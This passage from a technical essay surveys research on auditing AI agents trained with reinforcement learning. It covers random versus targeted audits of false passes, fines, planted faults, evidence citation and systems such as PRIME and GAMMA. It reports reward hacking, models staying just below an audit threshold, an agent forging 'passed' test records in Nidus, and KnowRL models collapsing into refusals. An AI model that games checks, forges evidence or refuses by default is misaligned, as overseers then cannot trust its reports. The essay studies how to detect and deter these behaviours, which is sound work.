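Sakib and colleagues favour auditing groups with *more* passes, rather than starting with those that have the fewest. As in the previous section, the choice depends on the aim. Auditing groups with many passes helps estimate the full test results, because those groups add more uncertainty to the estimate. Auditing groups with few passes first targets the false passes that training reinforces most strongly.

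It also matters whether the audit penalty is applied before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a Countdown group of eight contains four false passes and four failures, and the audit catches one false pass and scores it −5.9. After the division, the caught attempt gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught false passes get +0.59 each. The penalty lowers the group's average so much that the uncaught false passes look good by comparison. In the run that combined the penalty with this division, false passes stayed at 19%.

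Li and colleagues also adapted the partial-audit correction that Moya and colleagues had used successfully in the digit task. The original rule made the model collapse within one training step, so Li and colleagues had to change it, and its mathematical guarantees no longer applied. With the changed rule, false passes in Countdown rose to 65%.

### Checking one answer in twenty

Inverse-propensity weighting did much better in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, where Wang trained a half-billion-parameter model on short sums. Each prompt included an answer from a "classmate" that was right 30% of the time. Half of the weak score came from a classifier that estimated whether the model's answer was right, and the other half rewarded agreement with the classmate. The strong check was a program that compared the model's answer with the true result.

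| Reward | Answers checked | Final accuracy | Answers copied from the classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak score only | 0% | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| True result if checked, weak score otherwise | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| True result if checked, weak score otherwise | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Weak score plus weighted correction | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| Weighted true result, zero if unchecked | 5% | 97.5% | 31.7% |
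| True result | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

Replacing the weak score whenever the true result was available achieved almost nothing, and a small example shows why. Suppose the weak score is 0.6 for a wrong answer copied from the classmate and 0.4 for a right answer that disagrees with the classmate. If the trainer replaces 5% of these scores with 0 and 1, the averages become 0.57 and 0.43, so copying still scores higher. At 20%, they become 0.48 and 0.52, so the right answer scores only slightly higher. With weighting, the averages are 0 and 1 at any audit probability.

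With 5% checking, a run used about 1,300 strong checks for 25,600 answers, but building the classifier had taken another 4,096 checks. The reward that ignored unchecked answers needed no classifier, and the model trained with it did just as well by the end, though it learned more slowly.

Wang also tried a version of the allocation rule from the previous section, checking more answers where the weak score was likely to be further off. Accuracy averaged over the whole run was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for equal checking. With three runs of each, the difference is too small to count as a benefit.

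It is unclear why noise did so little harm here when it lowered accuracy by several points in Countdown, even with far more frequent audits. The reason may be that the sums were easy. The model could probably solve most of them before training, so most groups would have contained correct answers. In such groups, a caught error scores below average even if it scores the same as any other failure, and the model can move toward the correct answers. An agent that has never managed to restore a backup would have no successful attempts to move toward.

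### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Many claims have no simple right answer for a grader to check them against. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues also ran audits on open-ended responses, using the Qwen model and the Qwen-based reward model that rewarded confident detail. The strong check was the average score of two larger reward models. An audited response received this strong score instead of the Qwen-based model's weak score, and was penalized if the weak score exceeded the strong one by more than a set tolerance.

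The experiments kept the product of the audit probability and the fine rate at 1. Becker's simplest theory predicts that combinations with the same product deter equally well. To measure quality, two model judges compared the model's responses before and after this training.

| Responses audited | Fine rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
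| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |
| All | No fine | 75.7% |

Rare, severe audits were barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. Their training method didn't divide by the standard deviation, so nothing capped the fines. The most negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at a 20% audit rate and −28.7 at a 2% audit rate.

Each update used 512 responses, and the tolerance was set so that about a tenth of the original model's responses would exceed it. At the start of training, 2% audits would therefore fine about one response per update, and 20% audits about ten. A single very large fine discourages everything in the fined response, including the parts unrelated to the inflated score.

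This and the −11.5 penalty that Li and colleagues tried suggest that Becker's trade of fewer audits for heavier fines works badly in training. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the heavy fine, and without that division the fine is large enough to make the update erratic.

Nearly all of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. Raising it to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a percentage point, less than the variation between runs. Besides any deterrent effect, more frequent audits give the model more strong scores to learn from. At 5%, audits without fines added 1.4 points, and the fines added another 2.9. Wang and colleagues didn't make the same comparison at 20%, so the strong scores may account for more of the gain there.

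The rare audits did halve the share of the weak score's rise that the strong score didn't support, from 41% to 20%. As with the programming problems, the model exploited the weak check less without doing better work.

### What to target

Wang and colleagues also tested a targeted audit, which checked a response whenever the Qwen-based reward model scored it much higher than the Llama-based one did. The threshold was set to flag 5% of the original model's responses. The win rate was 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But as the model changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit ended up checking about 8% of responses. Per thousand responses checked, it improved the win rate by about as much as randomly auditing 5% of responses.

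A fixed threshold also gives a model a reason to stay just below it, much as some taxpayers report incomes just below the level that triggers an inspection. Under the targeted audit, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Any evasion was also too small to reduce the total number of audits, which rose.

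Li and colleagues targeted checks differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict their finding that targeting made the difference between success and failure. One study used disagreement between two reward models, which is a sign that the weak score may be wrong, while the other used the number of passes in a group, which determines how strongly a wrong score would affect the model.

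A study of maths training lets us compare both kinds of target. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without an answer key, using the majority vote among a model's own answers as the weak check. They could obtain the true answer to 20% of the problems and compared ways to choose those problems. The table gives an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six maths tests.

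| Problems that got the true answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| A random 20% | 35.5% |
| The 20% with the most divided vote | 36.9% |
| The 20% where the true answer changes the advantages most | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by a prediction of that change, with doubtful problems dropped | 43.6% |
| All | 44.6% |

Getting true answers for randomly chosen problems worked no better than having none, and choosing the most uncertain problems barely helped. Choosing the problems whose true answers would change the advantages most helped all but the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. If 10 of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other 6 are right, the majority vote rewards the 10, and learning the true answer reverses the sign of every advantage. If the vote is already right, the true answer leaves the advantages unchanged.

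Computing this change requires knowing the answer, so the method in the fifth row predicts it from signals such as the spread of answers and the model's internal activity. Its score comes partly from better targeting and partly from discarding problems whose vote looks unreliable. Training only on the problems with true answers also beat training on a mix of those problems and ones with unreliable votes.

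In Countdown, Li and colleagues tested the same criterion with the strong check's results supplied in advance. It matched fewest-first audits with 648 strong checks instead of 1,403. Better predictions of where audits matter could therefore save about half of the checks, at least in that task.

The evidence suggests that targeting helps when it finds the errors that most influence the model, but adds little when it only finds doubtful cases. Random audits can also work if the correction is large enough given the audit probability and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't then shrink it. In Countdown, random group audits failed when they used a fixed score of 2b − a. The two unbiased corrections, which aimed to produce that score's effect on average, cut false passes to about 2% or less.

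Targeting by pass count could also create a blind spot in groups with many passes. When Li and colleagues audited the lowest-pass groups but gave caught false passes a score of b, false passes spread. The share of them in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16, which this rule seldom selected, rose from about half to over 80%. Making a small share of the audits random would at least reveal such a shift.

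### Cheap stand-ins for costly checks

The checks treated as costly in these experiments were all inexpensive to run. Li and colleagues ran their strong checks on every attempt to measure the results, and limited only how many the training could use. Wang's check was a program that compared two integers, and Wang, Lu and colleagues took their true answers from an existing dataset. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps. None of the studies sampled restore tests or human review of agents' reports. Wang names an experiment on a tool-using agent with real prices for checks as the next step.

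A truly expensive check would make this method costly and slow. A fewest-first run on the programming task took about two hours on one graphics processor and used about 1,350 strong checks. At the previous section's illustrative price of $20 per restore test, those checks would cost $27,000. Copying back one 2-terabyte database would take 2.8 hours, longer than the whole run. The restores also couldn't start early, because the method selects groups to audit only after the weak results for the entire batch are in.

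Errors in the strong check would be a bigger problem too. Li and colleagues assume the strong check is always right, but the students who reviewed rewrites of agent skills were wrong more than one time in seven, even with tests to help them. Fewest-first audits would concentrate such errors on rare successes. If only one of 16 attempts passes, its advantage is 3.75, the highest possible in a group of that size. If a reviewer wrongly rejects that attempt, a score of 2b − a changes its advantage to −3.75, so the model learns to avoid the one approach that worked.

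Claims in reports also differ from solutions to programming problems, because any agent can write "The backup can be restored" whether or not it can do the work. If all 16 attempts make that claim falsely and otherwise score the same, auditing all of them lowers every score by the same amount, so every advantage stays at zero. GRPO can discourage the claim only if at least one attempt in the group leaves it out or admits that nobody tested the backup.

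## Ways to make a claim cheaper to check

The builders of a training environment largely determine the cost of each check by choosing the tasks, data, tools and report format. The budget calculations so far took that cost as given. Builders can lower it by planting the answer before the agent starts, shrinking the data, making the agent supply its evidence, or rewarding narrower claims.

### Planting the answer

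Checking an agent's claim about what caused a crash can take many runs. If the checkers caused the crash themselves, they only have to compare the agent's answer with their own record. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that plants faults in systems of cooperating agents. The software intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools or other agents, introduces a fault such as a 15-second delay, and writes the fault's type and location to a separate record.

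Planting a bug also makes its repair easier to check. If a crash occurs in 10% of runs, it takes 29 clean runs to rule it out with 95% confidence. But builders who planted the crash know what triggers it, so they can apply the trigger every time and check the repair in one run. The ordinary tests still have to show that the repair broke nothing else.

The planted fault has to be the real cause of the failure. *AgentTrace* (2026) confirmed this for its 550 scenarios by removing each bug and checking that the error disappeared. The edit that plants the fault also mustn't leave traces that give it away. *CatchBench* (2026), which plants one fault in each of 188 recorded coding runs, tests whether a simple detector can use such traces to tell edited runs from clean ones. An agent trained on tasks that fail this test could learn to spot the edit instead of diagnosing the fault.

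Real bugs avoid that problem. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) uses failures from production systems and identifies the cause from the developers' fix. It removes later comments that reveal the answer and excludes fixes so large that the cause is ambiguous. The drawback is that an agent may find or remember a published fix.

Planting known defects, as OverclaimBench does, lets a grader check whether an agent found them, but the claim "There are no other defects" is as hard to check as before. An agent may even lose points for reporting a real defect that nobody planted. Sanayei and colleagues avoided these problems in their 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs by asking one narrow question about each edit. They knew the right verdicts in advance, so they needed no human labels.

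### Shrinking the case

At 200 megabytes per second, copying back a 50-megabyte database takes a quarter of a second, compared with 2.8 hours for 2 terabytes. Preparing a container would take longer than restoring the smaller database. At the earlier estimate of 0.15 cents per container check, testing that restore in each of 100,000 rollouts would cost about $150 instead of $4 million.

Restoring a small copy can reveal a wrong command, an unreadable file or a missing table. It would have revealed both GitLab's mismatched backup program and its lost webhooks.

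Many other failures don't need a large system either. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen serious failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and a unit test, which runs a small piece of code on its own, could reproduce 77%. But most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order, so a small environment should keep the sequence of events, such as a write during the backup followed by a restart. Testers can also trigger some failures that seem to need a large system. For example, one database starts a certain service only when a table outgrows a threshold, but a tester can start that service by hand.

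Other faults appear only at scale. For *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026) searched more than 199,000 issue reports from ten systems and found 444 such faults, of which 176 depended on the amount of data. In one case from another category, a routine that logged the status of machines leaving a cluster ran out of memory when there were about 2,000 of them. The two studies don't conflict, because one sampled failures of all kinds and counted machines, while the other looked specifically for faults that small tests miss.

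Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects its data, explains why large restores differ from small ones. After three years of daily incremental backups, which store only what has changed, a full restore has to process a chain of more than 1,000 backups, any of which could fail. A restore test should also confirm that there are enough machines and that the restore finishes in a reasonable time. A 50-megabyte restore can't confirm either, so it doesn't support the claim that a production restore will work.

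In training, though, the agent's claim is about the small database, so restoring that database settles it. The habit of testing may not carry over to real work. An agent saves almost no effort by skipping a restore that takes seconds, so it might learn to run quick restores and still skip three-hour ones. Including a few slow restores in training would help show whether this happens.

There is some evidence that skills carry over. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build machine-learning models. The original tasks averaged about 4 million examples, and running an agent's code took 196 seconds on average. Cutting the data would have invalidated the fixed test sets and the human scores used for comparison, so they generated 848 new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. They planted a hidden rule in each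 task's data that determined the right answers. In a road-damage task, for instance, the rule might link severity to the share of edge pixels in a photo. Running the code for the new tasks took 14 seconds.

After this training, the largest model won medals in six of 22 full-size competitions (27.3%), up from three (13.6%). Its medal rate was the same in a different agent framework. On a separate set of 62 tasks, its score relative to human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6. These results measure the agents' skill, not whether their reports are true.

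### Making the agent supply the evidence

The environment can require every claim to cite a tool call, a file location or a command that anyone can rerun, and give no credit for a claim without one. The grader can then go straight to the evidence instead of searching for it, which often takes most of the effort.

The strongest citation is one the grader can rerun. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a reported bug counts only if the software around the model reproduces it from an input the agent supplied.

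*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) applies a no-credit rule when training an agent to write weather reports with reinforcement learning. The server records whether the agent successfully accessed the dataset and a forecast, and whether it received at least one verified finding. If any of these is missing, the rollout gets a fixed reward of −0.05, however good the report looks to a model judge. The check takes only a lookup, but it applies to the report as a whole, so an agent that meets all three conditions could still add an unsupported sentence.

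A stricter method is to require evidence for each claim. *REPORT-OPS* (2026), a system that writes reports on the operation of large computers, checks claims against recorded evidence before releasing them. This raised the precision of its support for claims from 40.6% to 90.1%, but the reports did not improve overall. With the check, 68.6% of reports passed an overall quality standard, compared with 70.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

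### How PRIME limits what an agent may report

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, designed a system for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In their example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and either:

- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a reference to a published advisory, with a link.

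Each sufficient combination is an "evidence route". PRIME works as follows:

1. Before any checking, a person or a model writes down the possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest, and the routes to each. The runtime, a program separate from the agent, stores a hash of these rules so that nobody can rewrite them to fit the results.
2. The agent requests checks, and the runtime records each result in a ledger. Every new check or attempt to report a conclusion uses one request from a fixed budget, while repeating a check is free.
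3. The runtime refuses any conclusion that lacks a complete route in the ledger.
4. It also looks for the strongest conclusion still within reach and tells the agent which checks would complete the cheapest route to it.
5. If the agent stops early, the runtime can run those checks itself.

If the agent finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory, the runtime rejects the report and directs the agent to the published advisory instead.

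Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records, with a limit of 20 requests. Reporting a conclusion that the records support scores 33.3 if the conclusion is weak, 66.7 if it is medium and 100 if it is strong. Anything else scores zero. Because many records support only weaker conclusions, the highest possible average is 59.2.

| What the agent had | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Average score |
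|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Tools, the routes and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| The runtime's refusals | 0% | 30.1 |
| Refusals and directions | 0% | 45.5 |
| Refusals, directions and a runtime that finishes the checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the rules made it report more conclusions, including more unsupported ones. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its ledger contained a failed check on every route. Refusals alone stopped this, but the agent then often settled for a weak conclusion when a few more checks would have supported a stronger one.

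The zeros are less impressive because the rules that PRIME enforced also defined the right answers, and the checks were exact. When a model had to judge some of the evidence from text, 4.6% of tasks ended in an unsupported conclusion. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first cut this to 0.8%, but added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score.

Wrong rules also cause errors. A model wrote rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results, and a script applied them to 1,999 real trial registrations. According to an independent tracker, 70 of the conclusions were too strong. The rules had left out a certification that can extend the reporting deadline, and 55 of the 70 involved that certification.

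Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that a plain script can check a claim without an agent when the evidence is in known places. They didn't train a model with PRIME. Anyone who did would have to penalise refused attempts, because blocking a false claim at runtime without a penalty would do little to train the model to stop making it.

### Four verdicts instead of two

PRIME either allows a conclusion or refuses it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, use four verdicts for a robot that has to remember what it saw. One model writes short notes about events, and another reads the notes and chooses the robot's next step. A program checks each claim against the camera images before it takes effect. The claims concern events, progress or an object's location, and each type has its own test. The program can:

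- **admit** the claim, for example that the robot pressed a button, once the button disappears under the gripper
- **defer** it while the button is still visible, and check again at the next step
- **correct** it, for example by replacing a wrong position with that of the nearest matching object
- **reject** it if it is a duplicate, or if it belongs to a type of claim that only a program may make

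The last rule exists because the model could judge the direction of a movement no better than chance, even after training on 1,600 episodes. A program can calculate the direction with one line of arithmetic, so the program now writes those claims. Similarly, an agent's runtime could fill in "225 tests passed" from the test output, so the model never has to state the number.

The robot completed 66.0% of its tasks with all four verdicts and 51.2% with no checks. The rate was 62.7% without deferral, 65.0% without correction, and 55.1% without rejection. Most of the benefit of rejection came from two tasks about the direction of movement. The checks helped more with a much smaller model, raising the success rate from 32.3% to 57.4%.

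The same rules shaped the training examples. Each note appears only at the moment the images show its evidence, and notes omit any position the model had no way to determine, because otherwise the model would learn to invent positions. The trained model still reported some actions as complete at the time they usually happen rather than when the images showed them happening, so the checks remained necessary after training.

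### Narrowing the claim

A narrower claim can be easier to check. Checking "The backup can be restored" requires restoring it, while checking "The backup file was written; no restore was tried" requires only looking at the storage and a complete log. The narrower claim also makes clear what remains to be done.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly credited a telescope with the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative. In tests on five models, replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones gave a better balance between accuracy and retained information than deleting the claims, by up to 36% on the paper's measure.

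In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring rule that could also serve as a reward. A supported specific claim scores 1, a supported vaguer version 0.6, an omitted claim 0 and an unsupported claim −1. On 11,705 claims from long answers, the original text averaged 0.846. Withholding whole answers lowered the average to 0.607. Deleting doubtful claims raised it to 0.902, and making them vaguer where possible raised it slightly more, to 0.913. Both studies edited finished answers and didn't use the scores to train a model.

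Under this rule, a specific claim with probability q of being true scores 2q − 1 on average, while a narrower claim that is certain to be true scores 0.6. The agent should therefore make the specific claim only if q is above 0.8, and whichever claim it chooses this way will score higher on average than silence.

Credit for the narrower claim also reduces the number of audits needed for deterrence. If the honest narrow claim earns h instead of nothing, the earlier threshold, with gain g and penalty F, becomes:

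**p > (g − h) / (g + F)**

With g and F both equal to 1, an h of 0.6 lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%, but the agent then gains only 0.4 by testing the backup. A smaller h gives the agent more reason to run the test but requires more audits. A truthful "I tried a restore and it failed" should earn as much as a truthful report of success, or the agent would have a reason not to test.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer is riskier. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than two-thirds sure. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced KnowRL, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped a preparatory training stage collapsed into refusals. The model that KnowRL's developers released also declined most questions on a standard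 test.

Rewarding the number of true claims has the opposite problem. One part of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* divides the number of true claims by one more than the total number of claims. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim earns 0.5 and an answer with ten earns 0.91. This discourages very short answers, but counting claims also encourages the padding described earlier.

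A safer reward uses a fixed list of points that the report must cover, such as whether the backup restores. For each point, the grader credits only the strongest supported claim, as PRIME's score does. Extra true sentences then add nothing to the score, and leaving out a required point scores lower than an honest admission.

### Irrelevant evidence, forgeries and lost inferences

An agent can cite a real log entry that doesn't support its claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether the evidence is good enough. It has to support the specific action or conclusion, not just mention the same file or topic. A record of a plan doesn't show that the action was completed, and a record of an attempt doesn't show that it succeeded. A program can apply some of these criteria, for example by reading a command's exit status, but others need a model judge. Citations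 therefore save the checker from having to find the evidence, but not always from having to interpret it.

Agents can also forge evidence. *Nidus* (2026) reports that during the system's development, an agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The developers changed the system so that agents can submit evidence only through a tool that runs the tests. Signed receipts are likewise meant to stop agents from forging records of tool calls.

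Citations make reports longer, but the computing cost is small. At the price used earlier, ten-token references for 50 claims would cost about 2.5 cents. The agent can put them in a separate file so readers don't have to see them. Not every sentence needs a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents using a reward in which a model judge checks whether each uncited claim needed a citation and whether the cited sources are relevant. The relevance check discourages agents from attaching every source they found.

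The more serious drawback is that agents may stop drawing useful conclusions. Suppose three backups failed, each within a minute of a scheduled cleanup job. An agent that earns credit only for what the log directly records would list the times and leave out the likely cause, which is what the owner most needs to know. The report format can allow statements labelled as inferences, with citations for their premises. The grader can check the premises easily, but it still has to decide how much credit the inference deserves. In some tasks the builders can plant the cause, so a correct diagnosis can earn full credit even though it doesn't appear in the log.
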